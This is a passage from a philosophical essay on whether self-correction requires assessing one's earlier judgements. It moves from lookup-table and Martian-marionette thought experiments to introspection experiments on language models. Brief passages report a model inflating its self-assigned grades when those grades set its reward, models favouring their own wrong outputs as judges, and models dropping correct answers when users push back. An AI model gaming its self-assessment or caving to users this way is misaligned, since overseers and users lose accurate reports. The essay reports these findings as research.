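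The argument also applies to systems that do more than type. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Having such eyes is no reason to deny that the Martians think. There are only finitely many such pictures, and only finitely many sequences of them in a given time, so programmers could in principle write a table with an entry for each sequence. A robot with such a table could walk to the river, stop relying on the notice and message Ana's colleague.

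The argument depends on the second line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence on display belongs to its programmers. If it prints a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. But he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, so he takes the basic trouble to be its overly simple processing rather than its borrowed intelligence. He admits he can't say exactly what richer processing would involve. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, which doesn't require a theory of life.

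That comparison is fair only if the machine's lack of intelligence is as obvious as the lifelessness of a paper clip, and not everyone thinks it is. If Block is right, the machine can't correct itself, because it never believed the bridge was closed. But even someone who thinks the machine has beliefs might argue that it doesn't correct itself, because it never assesses them.

### The Martian marionette

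In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke describes a human body with no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, which Martians have supplied with a vast number of conditionals specifying what a typical human would do given any past history and current stimulation. The computer also keeps track of the body's history, so it can make the body behave in every situation as a person would. Peacocke thinks the body is just a Martian marionette and has no beliefs or desires, even if we count the computer as part of it.

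If the body told Ben at eight that the bridge was closed and Ben now says it is open, one of the conditionals will make the body say "I was wrong this morning" and look embarrassed. The computer has a record of what the body said. But Peacocke objects that none of the computer's states are related in the way we take belief, experience, memory and intention to be related. In this case, no memory of having thought the bridge was closed combines with a new belief to produce a third state.

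The Martian setting has some influence on how people react to this story. Byrne, who finds Peacocke's verdict debatable, points out that neither the Martians nor the distance should matter. If somebody shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the skull, we ought to say the same about the body's mental life as before. If the Martians did matter, that would be awkward for an interpretationist, because an interpreter would have to know whether the puppeteers were thinkers. They might themselves be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and so on.

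Dennett says that if the computer controls only this body, the body's owner has a silicon brain in an unusual place. If it coordinates many bodies, he says, the program is the agent and the bodies are its puppets. Cameron agrees with Dennett that the body can think, but notes that Dennett doesn't address how the computer's states are related, which is the feature Peacocke cares about.

### Does it matter that nobody could build the table?

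The table for an hour's conversation wouldn't fit into the known universe, so one might object that no theory of mind has to deal with it. Block replies that behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable machine can refute such a claim. Cameron thinks that interpretationists should accept this reply, although they reject Block's conclusion. They hold that our concept of thought doesn't depend on what happens inside a thinker, and it would be odd if the concept did depend on how much information physics allows in a given space.

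Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without such explosive growth in the resources needed. Block answers that this sets a condition on inner processing and so concedes psychologism. He also doubts that human beings would meet a strict version of the condition, since our own methods might only postpone the explosion long enough for everyday life.

The table's size still matters to an engineer. Suppose Ben tells the machine his name and says that he will ask for it later. The table needs a separate branch for every name he might give. The obvious shortcut is to add a slot that holds the name, so that all those conversations can share one branch. McDermott forbids such shortcuts because he wants to test the argument on a machine that is just a table. For corrections, the equivalent shortcut would be a slot for each earlier answer and one rule for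 comparing an answer with the truth.

A table that judges ten yes-or-no answers needs an entry for every combination of possible answers and possible truths, which comes to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. A rule for judging one answer needs to cover only four cases, and the machine can use it ten times. So anyone building a real self-correcting system would have a strong reason to make it store its answers and compare them with the truth, but Block's opponents can accept that.

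### Could the machine's history disqualify it?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Cameron describes Ben-Yami's comparison with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with lines that Cyrano whispers from under her balcony. Christian would have spoken nonsense if Cyrano had whispered it, so he has no gift for poetry. The machine likewise prints whatever its programmers gave it, so Ben-Yami thinks it lacks any general capacity of its own. An interpreter could learn this from the machine's past without looking inside it, so a behaviourist can accept the explanation.

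Cameron finds the comparison weak. Cyrano has to hear Roxane before he can help, whereas the programmers may have died years before Ben types anything. Any thinker would respond oddly if whatever supports its thinking had gone wrong, so this dependence isn't special to the machine. Christian is no poet, but he may well think the thoughts he repeats. She adds that some religious believers hold that God settled everyone's thoughts and actions in advance, yet they don't conclude that nobody thinks.

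McDermott is closer to Ben-Yami on this point. If an actor answers the judge live and the organisers present the answers as a machine's, they are cheating. It would still be cheating if a crowd of actors recorded an answer to each possible next remark just before the judge made one, or if they worked two or three turns ahead. McDermott sees no point at which working further ahead would mean that the judge was no longer dealing with the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people wrote by acting out the conversations. His argument doesn't apply to the table that arose by cosmic accident.

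The machine's corrections are also hard to trace to its programmers. The programmer who wrote "Then I was wrong earlier" had never thought that Ben's bridge was closed, and may never have heard of it. Cameron makes a similar point about remarks such as "What a beautiful sunrise", which the programmers wrote without having the thought. If anyone in the story judged the bridge closed and then took that judgement back, it was the machine.

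William Child suggests a different fault in the machine's history, based on Davidson's "swampman". Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance forms a perfect replica of Davidson, which talks as he would. Davidson denied that the replica would have thoughts, because it had never encountered the things it seemed to talk about. The lookup-table machine has never encountered a bridge either. Cameron replies that its programmers have, which connects its words with bridges indirectly. We could also give the machine its own history by having it control a robot that spends twenty years in Ana's town, crossing bridges and misreading notices, with every movement still coming from the table. Its reply at noon would then depend on its own dealings with the bridge, and anyone who still denied that it thinks would have to object to its processing rather than its history.

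### Do its earlier states cause its verdict in the right way?

In a passage that McDermott quotes, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that the state behind the machine's early responses plays "the wrong kind of role" in causing the state behind its later ones. Ana's judgement at eight left her with a memory that could combine with all sorts of later information to make her warn a neighbour, plan a detour, or stare at the cars on the bridge. By contrast, the machine's place in the table after Ben's first remark only determines which entries it can still reach. This objection applies whoever wrote the table, and it would explain why the machine could have a record and still not assess anything.

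One of McDermott's two replies is that any computer that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states and will probably never be in the same one twice. A diagram of everything the computer could do would therefore branch in the same way as Block's table, even if the computer stored beliefs in an orderly form and reasoned from them. So the branching pattern doesn't show that earlier states play the wrong role. This is true, but Block also stipulated that the machine finds its replies in a list.

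In his other reply, McDermott starts with a program that models the mind of a woman he calls Aunt Bertha, and assumes that it thinks if she does. Programmers often speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out a repeated step several times instead of sending the computer back to the start. Because the conversation has a time limit, they could in principle unroll the whole program until it consisted only of branches, one for each possible conversation. It would then be equivalent to the lookup table, although no actor had written any of it, and its outputs would have stayed the same throughout the unrolling. McDermott asks at what stage it stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

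For assessment, there may be an answer. Consider a small program that stores its answer about the bridge at eight, takes in the truth at noon, and prints "I was wrong" if the two differ. Written out in full, it has four branches:

| Answer at eight | Truth | Printed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | I was right. |
| Open | Closed | I was wrong. |
| Closed | Open | I was wrong. |
| Closed | Closed | I was right. |

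On each branch, both the answer and the truth are fixed, so whoever converts the program can work out in advance whether the answer is true and delete the instruction that compares the two. The deletion is a definite step, and one could say that the program stops assessing its answers at that point.

However, the program still has to find the right branch, which it can do only by testing what it answered and what the truth was. When there are only two possible answers, a comparison seems to require nothing more. An electronic circuit that compares two on-off signals does no more than this table. In a long conversation, the converted program lacks the single comparison that the original used for every subject. It treats its mistakes about bridges and its mistakes about libraries alike, but nothing in it is a common cause of both responses. Block and his allies could say that such a common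 cause is what distinguishes assessing a judgement from having a suitable verdict ready. McDermott would ask why the common cause matters if it never affects what the program does.

### Could the machine be a thinker after all?

Dennett and Cameron accept that the lookup-table machine can think, though for different reasons. Dennett imagines Oscar Wilde lying awake at night, preparing witty replies to likely remarks. We wouldn't think Wilde any less intelligent for preparing them, and Dennett says the machine similarly does its thinking at a strange time. Cameron objects that Wilde thought of his own replies. She also doubts that the machine and its programmers make up one thinker, since the machine may sincerely report that it has just had a new idea.

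She prefers Child's suggestion that we may be picturing the machine as a person who can find a square root only by looking it up in a table, and so doesn't fully understand square roots. But nobody inside the machine reads the table. The search takes place at what philosophers call the sub-personal level, among the processes that make a thinker's thoughts possible and of which the thinker is unaware. Ana knows nothing of the signals between her brain cells when she remembers the morning, and it would be silly to judge her memory by asking what the cells understand.

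On this view, what the machine believes depends on how it behaves as a whole. Cameron points out that it doesn't already believe everything in its table, and couldn't recite the conversations stored there. McDermott similarly says that the program might remember that Ben gave it three sums to do, but would never remember looking up its answers.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the machine must be stupid because looking things up is stupid. Cameron also suspects that some people's reaction is prejudice, and that it would fade after years of friendship with such a machine. But these points only remove reasons for denying that the machine thinks. She relies on interpretationism for a positive reason to say that it does, and she leaves open how the table could produce beliefs that cause one another in the right way.

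That open question matters for self-correction. If Ben asks Ana why she took back her claim, she says she found out the bridge was open. The machine would give the same explanation. Cameron can say that the explanation is true of the machine as a thinker, as it is of Ana, whatever their parts are doing. Block would say that the machine printed the retraction because the retraction was in the list. The machine's sincerity wouldn't settle which of them is right, since people who fail to notice a swapped photograph sincerely explain choices they never made.

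### Shoemaker on self-blindness

Sydney Shoemaker's work on self-knowledge contains an argument that favours the behavioural side. He asks whether a being could be "self-blind". Such a being would be rational and would have the concept of belief, but it could find out what it believed only as other people could, by observing what it said and did. Suppose George is like this. Shoemaker argues roughly as follows:

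1. George can see that something is wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", because nobody could inform people of the first half while admitting to the second.
2. So when he is ready to say that it is raining, he will also be ready to say that he believes it.
3. He can see that telling people what he believes helps them to cooperate with him, so he will do it when it is useful.
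4. So he will behave in every way as if he knew his own beliefs directly.
5. We then have no reason to deny that he knows them, and he isn't self-blind after all.

Shoemaker concludes that a rational being with the concept of belief can't be self-blind. He doesn't think such a being needs an inner scanner to detect its beliefs. On his view, if a being has enough rationality and the right concepts, believing that it is raining brings with it the belief that one believes it.

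Shoemaker also argued that a rational being has to be aware of its beliefs in order to adjust them to new evidence. The usual objection is that it needs only beliefs about the world to do this, as when Ana sees cars on the bridge and stops believing that it is closed. The objection also applies to what George says about his beliefs. If someone asks him whether he believes that it is raining, he can give an answer that sounds like a report on his mind just by looking out of the window and saying yes if it is raining.

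This method fails for past judgements. If Ben asks George at noon what he believed about the bridge at eight, and George answers by looking at the bridge, he will get it wrong. So revising his beliefs about the bridge couldn't by itself make George behave like Ana.

A critic could give George one more belief about the world. Suppose he remembers saying at eight o'clock that the bridge was closed, and now learns that it was open. He can conclude that what he said was false without thinking about his beliefs at all. But to behave like Ana in every respect, he has to treat that remark differently from a lie or a line rehearsed for a play. He apologises for having misled Ben but denies that he meant to, and he stops trusting the notice that had persuaded him. If he does all this because he takes his words to express what he thought at the time, it is hard to say what he still doesn't know about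 his earlier belief. The objection therefore works better against Shoemaker's claim about revising beliefs than against the idea that George could correct himself.

Even so, Shoemaker's argument can't show that the lookup-table machine has beliefs, because it starts from a rational being that already has them and asks whether that being could fail to know them. Block denies that the machine has any beliefs. He could accept everything Shoemaker says about George and add that the machine only behaves as George does. Shoemaker was a functionalist, so he didn't need to claim that behaviour alone makes something a believer. His account of how George knows his present beliefs also can't simply extend to past ones. By noon George no longer believes that the bridge was closed, so he can't know that he once believed it just by having the belief, and he needs some record of it.

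### The premise that divides the two sides

Suppose we grant, for the sake of argument, that the machine has beliefs. Block and Cameron could then agree that its place in the table is a record of its earlier judgements. They could also agree that it would have given a different verdict if its earlier judgement or the evidence had been suitably different. They would still disagree about this premise:

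*If a being's verdicts depend on its earlier judgements and on the evidence exactly as they would if it had compared the two, then it has compared the two.*

Someone who accepts the premise should say that the machine assesses its judgements and so corrects itself. A pure interpretationist will accept it, because on that view calling something a comparison is a way of interpreting what the being does, and the machine's behaviour supports that interpretation as well as Ana's does. Someone who rejects the premise thinks that a comparison is a further event, which might be missing even if the machine gives every verdict it should. Block is committed to rejecting it, and so are Peacocke, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson if they apply their objections to this case. Talking to the machine could not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same replies.

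The premise is only about assessment. Even if it is true, the system still needs a record, because its verdicts must depend on its earlier judgements. Nor would the system need a separate mechanism for inspecting its judgements if the premise were false, since it could make the comparison by ordinary reasoning.

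## What do tests on language models add?

We can't tell whether the lookup-table machine compares anything just by talking to it. With a language model, researchers can also change its internal states partway through a conversation and see whether it then gives a different verdict on what it said earlier.

A language model is a program that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT produce their answers like this:

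1. For each word of the conversation so far, the model computes a long series of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another.
2. From the activations at the last word, it computes a probability for every possible next word.
3. The program picks a word according to these probabilities and adds it to the conversation.
4. The model does the same for the new word, drawing on what it computed for the earlier ones.

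To save time, the program stores part of what the model computed for earlier words. If someone deletes these stored states, the model can rebuild them from the text.

Suppose a model prints "the bridge is closed", and Ben later asks it whether that was right. Its answer is recorded outside the model, in the text of the conversation, and inside it, in stored states that the model could recompute. The model might re-read the text or use the states that led to its answer. It might also do neither, and apologise because chatbots usually respond to such questions that way. In an ordinary conversation the text and the states match, so researchers have to make them differ to tell which the model used.

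### Putting words in a model's mouth

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He asked a model to read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and say what word came to mind. He wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's turn in place of its answer, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

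The models typically answered that it was an accident, and in this respect they did better than most of the people who were handed a swapped photograph. But they could have produced this answer in either of two ways. A model might compute from scratch what it would have said about a crooked painting, and find that "bread" is an unlikely answer. Or it might use internal states from before the word appeared, which already contained a prediction of its next words.

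To find out whether the earlier states mattered, Lindsey altered them. He recorded a model's activations when he asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for a hundred other words. This left a pattern that roughly stood for bread. He then added the pattern to the activations for the words of the sentence, as if the model had been thinking of bread while it read about the painting. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and forced words under three conditions: no added pattern, the pattern for the forced word, and the pattern for a different word.

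Adding the pattern for the forced word made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word less often, especially when the pattern was added in layers just past the middle of the model. Adding the same pattern after the forced word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say the word, had no similar effect. When a model accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people justify choices they never made.

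Lindsey tested nine released Claude models. Denials fell most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and fell less in many of the others. He picked the layer and strength that worked best for each model, so these results show the models' best rather than usual performance.

Lindsey cautions that he used only one or a few wordings for each experiment. Models never encounter added patterns in training, and a pattern may represent more than the word he intended. The Claude models also differ from one another in many ways, so he can't say why some did better. He also doesn't claim to have shown directly that a model represents its own states as its own.

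The test is also about whether a model meant a word, not whether the word was a mistake. Ana meant what she said about the bridge, but she was wrong. Still, she can't correct an earlier judgement unless she takes it to be hers, and the test examines that part of self-correction.

### Re-reading and consulting earlier states

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and inspect. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model answered the open request, then had to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

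Before the model reported who had started its answer, the researchers replaced its stored states for the open request with those for the specific request. If the model had freely chosen to write about pizza, for example, its stored states now fitted a request about haggis, and it wrongly reported that someone else had started its answer. The researchers could produce this error for all eight subjects they tried, though only with some timings of the swap.

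They also tried the reverse. They began the model's answer with words such as "Haggis is". In five subjects, the model normally detected that the words weren't its own, giving this a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, the stored states fitted the words, and the probability fell to 0.16 in one subject and below 0.01 in the other four.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished answering, just before its verdict. So the model seems to make the comparison when asked, without needing a monitor running from the start of its answer.

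G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intention to write about a certain topic and compares its answer with that intention. But the model may instead have compared its answer with the request. A model of this kind has access to earlier words only through the states it computed for them, so when the researchers replaced those states, they also changed the model's information about the request. An answer about pizza would look odd to anyone who thought the request was about haggis.

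A similar doubt applies to the forced words. If the model worked out afresh what the sentence brought to mind, it would start from its states for the sentence, and a representation of bread had been added to those. Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that he hadn't simply changed what it read. That helps, but a model might read a sentence correctly and still have altered associations with it.

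So re-reading an answer and consulting the states behind it are harder to separate in a language model than in Ana, whose text message and memory are in different places. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from states that carry little more than the words to states that carry what the model was about to say. His results support the claim that earlier states affect a model's verdict, but they don't show that the model looks up a stored intention.

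### Detecting a change that left no trace in the text

In a third experiment, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026, *Latent Introspection*) fixed the text of a first exchange in advance. They added the pattern for a concept, such as love or programming, while the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed that exchange. Then they stopped adding it and asked the model whether anyone had planted a concept. The text was the same whether or not they had added a pattern, so the model could detect the change only from its stored states.

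By default, the probability that the model would answer yes was 0.2 per cent without a planted concept and 0.3 per cent with one. When the researchers also gave it a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, these figures rose to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent. They could also tell from a layer near the model's output which of nine concepts it would pick. With the most helpful wording, it almost always identified programming but never identified cats or bread.

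These states meet the definition of an inner record, at least of what the researchers planted, and the model could sometimes retrieve what was in them. But the results varied widely. The same document that helped this model reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Planting a concept also made the first model answer yes up to 25.8 percentage points more often to unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Part of the effect may therefore be a general loss of certainty.

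In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a related worry about another of Lindsey's tests, in which he told a model that he might plant a thought in it and asked whether he had. Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about a fifth of the time, and it never reported detecting anything in 100 trials without one. Singh and colleagues point out that a planted thought is also unusual, so the model may have detected only that something was unusual.

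The researchers added trials in which they planted no thought but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported a planted thought here too. When asked to choose between a planted thought, a manipulative prompt and neither, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Other work from 2026 has mixed results. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected planted concepts at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across varied prompts. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can notice that something is wrong without being able to tell what. When they guess, they tend to name common, concrete things.

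This difference matters for self-correction. If Ana knew only that something odd had happened in her head at eight, she couldn't conclude that she had been wrong about the bridge. The forced-word test is less open to this criticism, because Lindsey also measured the effect of planting an unrelated word. Planting either word is unusual, so a general sense of oddness wouldn't explain why the matching word had a larger effect.

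Singh and colleagues also raise an objection that no test of accuracy could answer. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain quantity inside a model gets too large. The rule might be very reliable, but they don't think it would monitor the model's states as such. They therefore want evidence of how a model produces its reports as well as that the reports are right. Block would agree. A pure interpretationist would reply that the rule falls short because it does so little else, and that a system that used such reports the way Ana uses hers would need nothing more.

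### Does a model treat its own errors like someone else's?

A model that has retrieved its earlier answer still has to assess it. In a 2023 paper, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own reasoning without outside help. The models turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Those models are now several generations old. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often reject an earlier step in their reasoning.

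Developers also use models' assessments of their own work in training, which can inflate those assessments. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Africa and Ting in which a model's grades for its own work determined its rewards. The grades went up without a matching rise in accuracy.

To learn why a model misses its own mistakes, we can show it the same mistake attributed once to itself and once to someone else. Suppose "68 + 57 = 115" appears in the model's own turn in one conversation and in a message from Ben in another. If the model corrects Ben but not itself, an inability to add doesn't explain its failure. If it misses the error both times, it may have no information beyond what went into the original answer, like Fleming and Daw's rater when its signal is perfectly correlated with the chooser's.

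Some evidence suggests that models judge their own outputs too favourably. Agolli cites studies in which models acting as judges preferred their own outputs, even when those outputs were wrong. He also cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found in 2025 that showing a model its earlier answer made it more confident in that answer.

The label may be only part of the explanation. According to G. and Lindsey, work by Wataoka and colleagues suggests that judging models rate text more highly when it is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A mistake that was predictable to a model when it wrote the answer will probably be predictable when it rereads the answer. Rereading would then not be an independent check, and telling the model that Ben wrote the answer wouldn't help.

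But G. and Lindsey's own measurements suggest that the label matters too. They measured how uncertain a model was about the next word, using the quantity

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible word. H is zero when the model is sure of the next word and grows as it spreads its probability over more of them. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each read all the answers. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own. Llama-3.1-70B was also less uncertain when a text appeared in its own turn than when the same text appeared in the user's turn. A model that is surer of how its answer goes on might be less likely to break off and retract it, but G. and Lindsey didn't test this.

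They also found that this drop in uncertainty doesn't explain how Llama reports on its own answers. Swapping only the part of the stored state that involved the model's inner measures of surprise and uncertainty didn't change its verdict, while swapping the rest had the full effect. So a model can respond to words as its own without using that response when asked whether they were. Similarly, in the students who looked the wrong way, a brain signal followed their errors whether or not they reported them.

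Models also have the opposite fault. Agolli cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which models abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to contrary advice. If a model outputs "I was wrong" whenever Ben objects, it isn't assessing its answer, just as Ana wouldn't be assessing hers if she apologised whether it was right or wrong.

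### Keeping a conclusion that one judges unjustified

Even a model that assesses its conclusions well might not revise them accordingly. Agolli calls a being epistemically akratic if it believes something while believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief. In his example, an AI agent examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then finds no particular error but warns the agent that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning and judges that its conclusion is unjustified, but goes on believing it.

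Unlike Doyle's program, which revised its beliefs without assessing them, this agent assesses a belief and keeps it. It finds fault with its reasoning, as Ana might if she had been right about the bridge only by luck. It could hardly judge the conclusion false while still believing it.

Agolli shows that an agent might do worse if it dropped every conclusion it judged unjustified. He imagines 1,000 conclusions that have all received a warning, of which only 100 rest on sound reasoning. The agent keeps a conclusion when an inner signal, such as high confidence, is present. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning can't use this signal, so it relies on a separate cue, such as a quick check of one step, and approves a conclusion only when that cue is present.

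| Inner signal | Assessor's cue | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 |

The assessor is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But it is wrong about 57 of the 101 in the second row, the only row where the agent keeps conclusions that the assessor rejects. If the agent dropped all 101, it would lose 57 sound conclusions to get rid of 44 unsound ones. Agolli recommends that the agent keep these conclusions and go on reasoning from them, but check them before reporting them. The assessor is still good at picking out which conclusions need checking, because only one in 39 of the conclusions that the agent keeps and the assessor approves is unsound.

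In this example the verdict on a conclusion and the decision to keep it have different causes. Agolli proposes a test, called a double dissociation, to find out whether a real system works like this:

- Researchers change the inner signal but leave the evaluator's warning and track record as they were. The agent should change its mind about whether to keep the conclusion, but not about whether the conclusion is justified.
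- Researchers leave the signal alone and change the evaluator's track record. The agent should change its mind about whether the conclusion is justified, but it should still keep the conclusion as long as the signal is strong.

If both predictions came true, the agent's self-assessment would not control whether it keeps its conclusions. If changing the track record changed both the self-assessment and whether the agent keeps its conclusions, the first might control the second, or the warning might affect each separately.

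Agolli hasn't run the test and doesn't claim any existing system would pass it. He cites evidence that models' internal states contain information about their errors that isn't reflected in their answers when they are asked. Orgad and colleagues trained a simple program to pick out a model's wrong answers from its internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.85 for one model on one set of questions, while asking that model whether its answers were true scored 0.74. These scores concern whether answers are correct, but Agolli's test needs a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, which no study has yet measured.

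A system that passed would assess its conclusions through a process at least partly separate from the one that keeps them. A system that failed might still correct itself, since a single process could do both jobs, as Ana's ordinary reasoning seems to.

### Do language models have beliefs to correct?

This behaviour is self-correction only if the models make judgements. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing systems have beliefs on most theories of belief. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences.

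Park and colleagues built 25 such agents in 2023 and put them in a simulated town called Smallville. One began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. An interpretationist would say that the agent wanted to hold a party and had beliefs about its neighbours, because its behaviour is very hard to make sense of otherwise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that this conclusion doesn't depend on the agent having any particular inner structure.

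A language agent's files are outside its language model, but they are part of what the agent as a whole thinks with. So if the files record that the agent judged the bridge to be closed at eight, the agent has an inner record of its judgement, although the model has to read it like any other text. An interpretationist would still want to see what the agent did with the record, such as whether it warned the neighbours it had misled and stopped relying on the notice.

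Agolli cautions that if a model states a conclusion in reply to one prompt and denies that it is justified in reply to another, this alone doesn't show that the model holds two conflicting attitudes. He would look for a conclusion that the model relies on in further reasoning and action, and for a negative assessment of it that affects what the model reports and checks. An interpretationist can accept both conditions.

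A critic influenced by Brandom could grant this behaviour and still object that the agent only conforms to norms and isn't bound by them. A chess program that never makes an illegal move conforms to the rules of chess, but if a bug made it move a rook diagonally, nobody would accuse it of cheating. By contrast, when Ana says "I was wrong", she acknowledges a commitment that Ben can hold her to. The critic thinks that a model produces the same words only because its training made them likely. Once the conversation is over, a model without lasting memory can't even be reminded of what it told Ben.

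Memory is the easiest part of this to fix, since a language agent could store a record of its promises and retractions. On Beisecker's view, people also owe much of their rationality to training, so a history of training can't by itself show that someone isn't answerable. Papineau would deny that believers, even human ones, have to be bound by a norm of truth.

The critic's objection is more convincing when a model retracts every claim that is challenged, because its retractions then don't depend on whether it was wrong. It is less convincing against a system that takes back its false claims, stands by its true ones when Ben objects, and makes amends to the people it misled. A critic who thinks that even this system isn't bound by any norm has to explain what Ana has that it lacks, and this must be something other than a store of past judgements, since the system could have one too.
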